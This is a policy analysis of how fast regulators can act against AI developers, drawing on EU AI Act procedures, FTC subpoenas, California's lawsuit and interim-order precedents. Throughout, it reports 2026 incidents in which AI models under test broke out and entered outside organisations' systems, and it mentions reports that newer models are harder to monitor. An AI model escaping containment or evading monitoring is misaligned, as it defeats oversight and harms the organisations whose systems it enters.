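| Deadline for a decision | None | 15 months for investigations, or up to 27 in complex cases, from April 2027 | None |
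| Minimum time to answer findings | 21 days | Depends on national law | Four weeks |
| Right to an oral hearing | No, written reply only | Depends on national law | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover | 4% | 10% |
| Daily penalties | No clear power | Depends on national law | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Fine for breaking a commitment | No explicit ground | No EU-wide commitments procedure | Yes |
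| Where the company appeals | EU courts | National courts, and EU courts against the Board | EU courts |
| Fine during an appeal | Payment or bank guarantee | In Ireland, nothing to pay | Payment or bank guarantee |

The AI Act's procedure for fines is simpler than the one in antitrust, with a shorter minimum reply time and no oral hearing. But its sanctions are weaker, with fines of at most 3% of a company's turnover, while antitrust fines can reach 10%. Without daily penalties, companies also have less reason to hurry.

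Christoph expects central enforcement to avoid the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR. In the WhatsApp transparency case, a dispute among national authorities took up about a quarter of the time before the fine. A single enforcer would have avoided both that dispute and the separate appeals in Dublin and Luxembourg, and avoiding the appeals would probably have been the larger gain.

But central enforcement also means that if the AI Office is slow with a model provider, no other authority can take over the case. France, by contrast, could fine Google while Ireland was still investigating similar complaints about other companies. The Commission's long antitrust cases against Google show that a single enforcer can be slow.

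## How have regulators and AI companies dealt with each other so far?

The AI Office gained the power to fine model providers only four months ago, so there are no decisions or judgments yet. So far there have been requests, subpoenas, lawsuits and a good deal of public argument. Most of this activity concerns incidents in 2026 in which AI models got into outside organisations' systems without permission while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was testing them. The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident.

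| Date (2026) | Event | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | 0 |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers take effect | 12 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 34 |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms that more than 30 companies received them | 42 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents | 85 |
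| 14 October | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas both companies | 85 |
| 26 October | The FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | 97 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal EU cases could open within weeks | 136 |

### The AI Office's first four months

According to EUbusiness, the Commission had planned to spend the year before its powers took effect working closely with providers, especially those that signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, found supervision during that period "very cooperative". In May 2026 the American radio station KFGO carried a report that OpenAI had offered the Commission access, while talks with Anthropic were less advanced.

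The Commission's information requests of 24 August went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step that mostly concerned safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

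OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which cites the news site Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the replies, and the decision on formal cases could slip to January, as Stanciuc reports.

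The office used its powers quickly but has been slower to open formal cases. It had opened none after 124 days, whereas the Commission took 18 days to open one under the Digital Markets Act and less than four months under the Digital Services Act. The difference matters less than it seems because the office can investigate before opening a case.

Some of the delay came before any regulator was involved, and a company that reports late can gain months without litigation. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act requires on an incident in May, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. OpenAI did file a report on another incident from the spring, involving a German-language website. Such reports are due without undue delay, but a Commission spokesman would not say when OpenAI sent this one. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed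 an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that, according to Reuters, the company's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before disclosing it. Unclear rules may have contributed, because the code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the website incident fits neither category well, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

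### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The AI Act's definitions, like its exemption for testing before release, are an obstacle to applying it here. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reads three of them together. The term "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, and placing on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU. On this reading, a developer owes no duties under the Act for a model it has never supplied to anyone.

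Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made public the dispute over whether the EU AI Act covers testing, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides from the Euronews article. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as one the company has put into service.

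Accounts of how the Commission interprets the Act have differed. In September it told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole life, from the start of its large pre-training run (the longest stage of training) until its retirement. Under this interpretation, a developer could break the Act even if its model never left the laboratory. In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is closer to the September interpretation.

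The official's version is hard to find in the Act's text, though it sounds moderate. The Act's duties depend on supply, and an escaped model can harm people in the EU without anyone having supplied it. The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but this does little to help the Commission, because the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial rather than an escape.

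The whole-life reading has better support. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release and use, and the mention of development would do little if development were always exempt. A company could reply that this refers to the past development of models that have since been released. A recital also says that the duties should not apply to purely internal use of a model if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. OpenAI's incident affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews, so the company might not meet those conditions.

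The Commission could also argue that an unreleased version is part of a model already on the market, because its guidelines generally count later versions as the same model. Companies may use the same rule to gain time to comply, and a company that had done so would find it awkward to reject the guidelines when the Commission relied on them.

Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there was no clear consensus among scholars either, because the Act is "product legislation" built around the moment when something enters the market.

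If a company challenged a binding demand in court, a ruling could take one to three years. Other providers might hold back while the case was pending, and so might the AI Office, much as many Irish data protection fines waited for the WhatsApp case.

The office could try to avoid the question. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that the office check whether companies are keeping the promises they made in the code of practice, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. The office could also wait until the company releases the model, when the Act would clearly apply and the technical documentation would have to describe the developer's adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). But waiting exposes the public to the model before the regulator has looked into it. Pandit also warns that a provider can say it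 has fixed the problem or replaced the model.

In September a Commission spokesperson said that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission has a tactical reason to say this whether or not its lawyers agree, because asking legislators to close a legal gap would concede that the gap exists.

### American regulators used older laws

The United States has no general federal AI statute, and state AI transparency laws would not have covered these incidents, as Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) in September. American officials therefore relied on general laws against deception and public nuisance, which apply whether or not a company has released its model.

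In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI in November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices, according to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

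At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot allegedly caused. Florida was the first, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

A state afraid of a rich defendant would be unlikely to choose public nuisance, a broad and contested legal theory that invites a long fight. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint on that theory in 2000, and other Californian cities and counties joined the suit. They won at trial 13 years later and settled in 2019 for $305 million. California took 118 days to sue OpenAI, but the suit is only a first formal step, and the judge's decision could take years.

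The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI began in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas two weeks after it made the investigation public. In each subpoena, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC demands documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A company may ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow a subpoena, but if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

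Politics may have sped up this case. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", which had announced a few days earlier that AI companies must report incidents immediately. Anthropic, which had already sued the Pentagon, warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC sent its demands for executives' testimony on the day Anthropic pitched its share offering to investors. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), the administration's focus on the company appears to bear out the warning.

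An earlier FTC inquiry into OpenAI seems to have ended without action. In July 2023 the agency sent the company a 20-page demand about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people and about a security lapse that March. The FTC has announced neither a complaint nor a settlement since. The administration changed in January 2025, and in its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden in case they burdened innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing tool. Rytr had settled and posed no litigation threat, so the reversal suggests a change of political will. The same change could explain why the FTC has not acted against OpenAI, though the agency may have found too little evidence.

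California also has a frontier AI law, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bans misleading statements about compliance. In February the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). When a law holds a company to a document it wrote itself, the company can use vague wording in that document as a defence.

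### AI companies in court

Only a few disputes between AI developers and public authorities have reached a judgment. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023 and issued a temporary order against the service that same month. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, mainly for using personal data to train its models without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

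The fine was small for a company of OpenAI's size, but a ruling that its training lacked a legal basis could have encouraged authorities across Europe to bring similar cases. This is a good example of what Galanter called playing for rules.

OpenAI's wealth did not slow the Garante, which took about 21 months to fine it. The case against Luka, the much smaller company behind the Replika chatbot, took about 27 months, from the first order in February 2023 to the announcement of a €5 million fine in May 2025. OpenAI had no main EU office when its case began, so the Garante could act without the cross-border procedure that slowed the Irish cases. The defeat may make the Garante more careful with the next AI developer.

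The other suits challenge laws before anyone has enforced them. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, three days before the law took effect. xAI argued that the law would expose trade secrets and compel speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued.

xAI did better in Colorado. In April 2026 it sued over a state law against discrimination by AI systems, and the US Justice Department joined the case on its side. The state agreed to hold off enforcement, and in May legislators replaced the law with a narrower one. They had already postponed the original once, and the governor had doubts about it from the start, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason. Still, the company obtained a change in the law without a ruling on the merits. Such a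 suit also costs a regulator nothing in its own statistics, because a case that never starts has no duration.

X, the social network that merged with xAI in 2025, won a clearer victory that August, when a federal judge struck down a California law requiring large platforms to block deceptive AI-made election content.

### Cooperation with regulators

The industry has also accepted much regulation without contesting it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI promises in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* to keep strengthening its compliance with the Act but wants the rules to remain flexible.

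Signing the code is partly a legal strategy, because signatories can expect more trust from the AI Office and perhaps a lower fine. But OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to dispute the Act's reach over testing because the code they signed covers risk management.

Companies' views on legislation are mixed. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier AI law in September 2025, while OpenAI had opposed a stricter predecessor the year before. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Soares notes that Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Musk's company has nonetheless sued states over their AI laws.

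Companies and their executives also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours AI safeguards. Political spending seemed to protect the nuclear plants that Gordon and Hafer studied, but it did not protect OpenAI in 2026, perhaps because the Hugging Face incident was too public to ignore.

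### Signs of caution

This record shows little sign that the AI Office fears going to court. It put its most pointed questions to two of the richest companies it supervises. But sending a request takes little effort and carries little legal risk, so a fear of losing would show up only later. An office trying to avoid court would begin with "simple" requests, as the AI Office did in August, but so would any sensible office with 30 companies to question.

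All four companies' models were involved in the incidents, but the reported formal cases concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, which have little history with the Commission. Google and Meta have sued it repeatedly. This pattern would fit a regulator that avoids companies with a record of suing. Google's absence may instead be explained by its late disclosure, on 18 September, but Meta's incident was public by late August, when Borak listed it. Neither absence is strong evidence of avoidance, since the Commission doesn't publish the names of the companies it questions, and the two incidents may have been less serious.

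A shortage of staff could easily explain slow progress after August. About 40 people in the safety unit have to read more than 30 sets of replies and handle two urgent inquiries. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act at once. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups call on the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their own models. If the two inquiries advance while the other replies go unread, that will be a sign of the shortage.

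The explanation that the law is unclear has the most direct support so far, because the dispute over the law's scope began before any formal case. The Commission has separately pressed providers that have not published summaries of their training data, which the law plainly requires for released models. If those cases move quickly and cases about testing do not, the exemption is the likely cause, although a cautious regulator starting with its safest cases could produce the same pattern.

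If the Commission formally opens a case, it could accuse OpenAI of failing to control a model in testing, or only of late incident reports and missing documents. A narrow case could reflect either unclear law or fear of the company's lawyers. To tell which, one would need to see how the Commission treats a smaller provider whose model escapes in the same way.

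## Can a regulator act within days when an AI risk is urgent?

The requests and subpoenas that regulators have sent since the summer gather information, but they don't take a dangerous model out of use. The AI Office's quickest tool for doing so is Article 5(3) of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. It lets the Commission order interim measures against the provider of a general-purpose AI model before opening formal proceedings, which can include keeping the model off the market. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, 20 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The Commission had announced no interim order by early December.

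### What the Commission would have to show

Article 5(3) is a single sentence. The table breaks it into its conditions and adds proportionality, which EU law requires of any such order.

| Condition | Evidence the Commission would need | Likely answer from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects | Test results, incident logs or expert warnings that the damage could come before an ordinary case ends | The company has already fixed the model or restricted access to it |
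| A breach of the AI Act at first sight | Signs that the provider neglected a specific duty, such as assessing a risk or reporting an incident | It did its duty, or the Act does not cover the conduct |
| No formal proceedings yet | An order that predates the opening of the case | The power ended when the case opened |
| Proportionality | Reasons why a milder measure would not work | It offers to switch off one capability instead |

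The urgency test is looser than the one in antitrust law, where the Commission must show a risk of "serious and irreparable" harm. Proving urgency still requires a forecast. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, it relied on likely tenders by telecoms and cable companies for new equipment, a coming change of Wi-Fi standard, and competitors' evidence that they might leave the market (Kadar, 2019, *Interim Measures under Regulation 1/2003*, a Commission official's slides for a talk). The AI Office would have to make a similar forecast about what people might do with a model.

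A preliminary finding of a breach requires less proof than a final decision. In 1992 an EU court annulled the Commission's refusal to order interim measures for the French television channel La Cinq, because the Commission had insisted on a clear and flagrant breach, a stricter standard than the court required.

Article 5(3) requires a breach as well as a danger, and there may be one without the other. Suppose a provider assesses the risks, reports its incidents and still releases a model that helps people make weapons. The Commission would then have to argue that the safeguards were inadequate, which experts could dispute for months. It is much easier to prove that a document is missing, but that is weak evidence of an urgent danger.

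A provider could also argue that the Commission had no authority to create this power. The regulation cites two provisions of the AI Act as its legal basis, which concern model evaluations and the procedure for fines. The Act's list of powers over models does not mention interim measures, whereas Parliament and the Council wrote such powers into the DMA and the DSA. In 2025 the General Court annulled the DSA fee decisions because the Commission had put its method for calculating the fees in the wrong kind of legal act, so the argument is plausible.

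The EU's first antitrust regulation didn't mention interim measures either. But as Kadar recounts, the Court of Justice held in *Camera Care* (1980) that the power to end a breach included the power to take interim measures "indispensable" to using that power effectively. The Commission could cite this precedent to argue that its power to request a model's withdrawal also includes the power to take interim measures.

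It is also unclear what happens if a provider ignores an interim order, because the AI Act does not list this among its grounds for fining model providers. The Commission might have to repeat its demand as a request under Article 93 before it could impose a fine.

Article 5(3) sets no deadline and requires no hearing. If the product-safety rule that lets an authority act before holding a hearing in urgent cases applies here, the Commission could issue an order within days.

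### Asking a judge to suspend the order

A provider that challenges an interim order in the General Court can also ask the court's president to suspend it. The president can grant a temporary suspension before hearing the Commission, then decide whether to grant a longer one after hearing both sides.

The European Commission ordered IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales, to license competitors to use its map dividing Germany into 1,860 sales areas. IMS applied for a suspension on 6 August 2001, according to EUR-Lex. Four days later, the president of the Court of First Instance suspended the order until he could rule on the application (*IMS Health Inc. v Commission of the European Communities*, 2001). On 26 October he extended the suspension until the final judgment. The law firm Steptoe reports that he found the Commission's legal assessment seriously open to doubt and the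 harm not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order, and the court closed the case in 2005 without a judgment (Court of First Instance, *Case T-184/01*, 2005).

The Commission then imposed no antitrust interim measures for 18 years. The Dutch law firm Houthoff, in *A rare show of force*, thinks the IMS defeat most likely contributed to this. The gap is some of the best evidence in any of these fields that losing in court made a regulator timid, and it fits the worked model, in which a regulator that fears losing drops the urgent case.

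But the Commission had begun using the power less often before it lost. Seven of the nine interim decisions that Kadar lists from 1982 to 2001 date from 1992 or earlier. Steptoe attributes the rarity of these orders to the high burden of proof, which would deter a regulator even if it had never lost. American workplace safety regulators gave a similar reason for going decades without an emergency standard.

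An AI provider might find it harder than IMS to win a suspension. EU judges usually treat lost revenue as irreparable only if it threatens a company's survival, and large American developers earn much of their money outside the EU. Judges also give public health priority over commercial interests. In March 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef, seven days after the UK government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. The Court of Justice took 49 days to consider the UK's request for a suspension and refused it, despite the damage to British farmers. The Commission could act within a week partly because animal health law let it respond to a hazard without first finding a breach.

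A company can gain time by asking for an order to be suspended, even if the request fails. In June 2004, Microsoft asked for a suspension of the antitrust order the Commission had issued that year. The Commission chose not to enforce the order while the request was pending, and the judge refused the request 180 days after Microsoft made it.

### How quickly urgent orders have come

The table shows the urgent European orders most relevant to AI. The starting dates differ because the authorities learned of the conduct in different ways.

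| Order | Counted from | Time to order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority against ChatGPT, March 2023 | Leak of users' data | 10 days | OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, then restored it with changes 29 days after the order |
| Norway's data protection authority against Meta, July 2023 | EU court ruling on Meta's use of data | 10 days | Meta failed to stop the order in an Oslo court but did not comply |
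| Undertaking by X to the Irish High Court, August 2024 | X's first use of the data to train Grok | 93 days | X made the undertaking permanent in September |
| Italy's competition authority against Meta, December 2025 | New WhatsApp terms | 68 days | The Commission left Italy out of its own case |
| European Commission against Meta, June 2026 | New WhatsApp terms | 237 days | Meta appealed in August |
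| European Commission against Broadcom, October 2019 | Start of the investigation | About 12 months | Broadcom sued, then offered commitments |
| European Commission against IMS Health, July 2001 | Competitor's complaint | 196 days | A judge suspended the order 38 days later |

The ChatGPT case is the closest precedent for an order against an AI developer. On 20 March 2023 a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It did so without first hearing the company. To get its service back, OpenAI published more information about its use of data, let people object to that use and added an age check, all within six weeks of the leak. The fine in the same case took about 21 months, and a court annulled it.

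Ireland's DPC, whose large data protection cases usually take years, also acted quickly when it used an urgent procedure. X had been using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok chatbot since 7 May 2024. In early August the DPC asked the High Court to stop this, under a provision it had never used before as a lead authority. On 8 August X agreed to suspend the practice, and the DPC dropped the case in September when X made that promise permanent. The DPC saved time by going to court before issuing an order, because X had no decision to appeal. In February 2026 the DPC opened an ordinary inquiry into X and Grok, which brought its large investigations into X to five, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech*.

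The GDPR's urgency procedure lets a national authority bypass the lead authority in exceptional circumstances, but its order covers only its own country and lasts at most three months. On 14 July 2023 the Norwegian authority used the procedure to ban Meta from targeting advertising at people in Norway by tracking their behaviour. Meta went to court and lost in September, but it kept the advertising going and was fined one million kroner a day. Each day's fine was less than Meta's worldwide revenue for half a minute.

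To extend the ban, Norway had to ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board adopted on 27 October, 31 days after the request. On 10 November, the DPC banned the practice across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The emergency route took 119 days from the Norwegian order to the EEA-wide ban. Meta responded by offering users a "consent or pay" choice, for which the Commission later fined it under the DMA.

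### Two authorities and one company

The WhatsApp cases are a cleaner comparison because two authorities acted against the same company over the same conduct. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to exclude all general-purpose AI assistants except its own. Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating Meta AI, began an interim procedure on 25 November and considered Meta's written and oral arguments, according to the authority's *A576* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms* dates the order to 22 December, 27 days after the procedure began and 24 days before the new terms were due to apply to chatbots already on WhatsApp.

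The Commission opened its case against Meta on 4 December 2025, according to Verdict, and sent charges on 9 February 2026. On 4 March, Meta let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban, but it sent a second set of charges in April before ordering free access on 9 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). In May, Meta had also offered one free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. The order came 145 days after the terms excluding rivals first applied to existing chatbots.

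Meta had the same lawyers and money in both cases, so its litigation capacity can't explain why Italy acted faster than the Commission. The Italian authority had started earlier, and its order covered only one country. The Commission's longer procedure gave Meta more time to make partial concessions, and each concession could require officials to revise their case. An AI provider could delay an order in a similar way by releasing a small safety update whenever the AI Office was close to issuing one.

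The order requires Meta to keep WhatsApp access free for competitors until the investigation ends or until June 2029, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. This gives Meta a reason to want a quick final decision. Its appeal, reported in August (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*), does not suspend the order by itself.

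Broadcom's case shows that an interim order can also end a whole dispute early. The Commission sent its charges on 26 June 2019 and imposed the order 112 days later, after a written reply and an oral hearing. Vestager (2019), then the competition commissioner, said that proving cases to the necessary standard "cannot be compromised". Broadcom had 30 days to comply and sued in December. But in April 2020 it offered commitments, which the Commission made binding that October, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40608* (2020). The case took about two years, half as long as the average antitrust case.

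### Where a company needs permission to operate

In all of these cases, the company could carry on until an authority stopped it. In some industries, companies need permission first. California, for example, requires driverless car companies to hold a permit, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend.

On 2 October 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident and 11 days after the agency received the full video. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide. It never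 resumed driverless rides for the public, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Permits also make informal requests more effective. That August, the day after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune.

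Aviation shows that a regulator with the power to withdraw permission may not use it quickly. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. China grounded the model on 11 March and European regulators did so on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still saw no basis for grounding it on 12 March. New satellite data then linked the two crashes, and the FAA grounded the model on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

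The FAA had responded to the first crash within nine days, but only with instructions for pilots. An internal analysis that December estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. Boeing didn't have to sue to keep the planes flying, so the delay is better evidence that the FAA trusted Boeing too much than that it feared a legal fight.

After the grounding, delay harmed Boeing rather than its passengers. The FAA kept the plane grounded for 20 months, until November 2020, and the crisis cost the company around $20 billion. Boeing therefore had a strong incentive to supply evidence quickly. A company under investigation for abuse of dominance has an incentive to supply it slowly, as a comparison of antitrust and merger cases shows.

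Under the AI Act, the public bears most of the risk when enforcement is delayed. A provider must tell the Commission within two weeks that a model has reached the threshold for systemic risk, but it can release the model without the Commission's approval and keep earning revenue while officials gather evidence. If a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion came from the EU, each day off the European market would cost the company about $37 million in revenue, and each day an order was delayed would save it the same amount.

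A permission regime can also harm people when the regulator is wrong. If an AI model helps doctors or engineers, they lose it for as long as the review lasts, and a cautious official has little reason to hurry on their behalf. Smaller companies may also not survive a long suspension that a company like Boeing can absorb.

### A timeline for a dangerous model

Suppose outside researchers find that a released model gives workable instructions for making a dangerous virus, and the model's developer disputes this. The table adds up the shortest documented time for each step the AI Office might take. These times come from different authorities, and no regulator has yet matched all of them in one case.

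| Step | Days | Running total | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection to the first request for information | 22 | 22 | The AI Office's first requests, counted from the start of its powers |
| Provider's answer | 20 | 42 | Deadline that the Garante gave OpenAI in 2023 |
| Evaluation of the model | 7 | 49 | Upper limit for some testers of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, as the Financial Times reported |
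| Hearing and interim order | 27 | 76 | Italian WhatsApp order |
| Deadline to comply | 7 | 83 | The five working days that the Commission gave Meta |

The provider could apply for a suspension on the day of the order. If the court acted as quickly as it did in the IMS Health case, it would grant a temporary suspension on day 80, three days before the deadline to comply, and the model might never leave the market. The court president's fuller ruling would follow on day 157. This is the worst case, since a judge would hesitate to suspend a safety order without hearing the Commission.

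The estimate is probably too short. A week was enough for testers whose access the developer had arranged, but the AI Office would have to consult the AI Board, obtain access and produce results that could survive an appeal. The Commission has also never issued an interim order as quickly as the Italian authority did. Its fastest comparable stage, from the second set of charges against Meta to the order, took 55 days. With that figure, the order would come on day 104 instead of day 76.

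Developers release new models at about the same pace. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Anthropic released four versions of Opus, then its most capable line of models, between May 2025 and February 2026. The six gaps between each company's consecutive releases ranged from 29 to 111 days and averaged about 74. Even on the optimistic timeline, the order would arrive at about the time the developer was ready to replace the model.

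If the provider replaced the model, it might be unclear whether the order covered the new version. The Commission generally counts later versions as the same model, so a carefully worded order could apply to both. The provider would probably argue that the new version no longer has the problem, and the AI Office would have to test again.

The Commission could act faster by skipping the request for information and the evaluation, since Article 5(3) requires neither before an order. If the developer itself disclosed the problem, as OpenAI did in July, the facts might be clear enough for the Commission to act as quickly as the Garante did, in ten days. With seven days to comply, the model would leave the market on day 17. But the Commission would be more likely to lose in court, because it would have gathered less evidence.

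The fast European orders mostly concerned publicly visible conduct, under rules that authorities had already applied many times. The Garante could recognize a missing privacy notice, and the Italian competition authority could read WhatsApp's terms. A dangerous capability is harder to verify, and no court has interpreted the duties that apply to it. In urgent AI cases, unclear law and a lack of technical evidence are therefore at least as likely to cause delay as the developer's lawyers.

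Even a fast order may not reach the model that poses the risk. A ban on making a model available in the EU does not stop the developer from using it in its own laboratories or selling it elsewhere. The models behind the Hugging Face break-in were in a test environment, so a market ban would not have prevented it. If a developer has published a model's weights, an order can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

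The word "including" in Article 5(3) suggests that a market ban is only one example of an interim measure. The Commission could try ordering a developer to cut a test environment off from the internet, or to stop running an unreleased model until evaluators had examined it. It would still need to find an apparent breach of the AI Act, and the developer would argue that the Act doesn't cover testing before release.

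## What would speed up urgent action, and what would it cost in fairness and error?

Even if the AI Office matched the fastest known example at every step, it would need about 76 days to order a dangerous model off the market. Some current proposals would shorten part of that period, while others would keep its length but make the developer wait until it ended.

### Approval before training or release

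If a developer needed approval, it would have a reason to supply evidence quickly, as Boeing did after the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

Anthropic's chief executive outlined the most prominent current plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself, and "pacing the frontier". The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

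Anthropic is voluntarily trying a milder version. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as an emergency order is estimated to take, so a regulator would have some chance of acting before it ended. At the pace the AI Office set in August, a 14-day wait would end before it had sent its first request. Both waits cover only the model's use in building its successors, so a regulator would need a separate power to hold back a public release.

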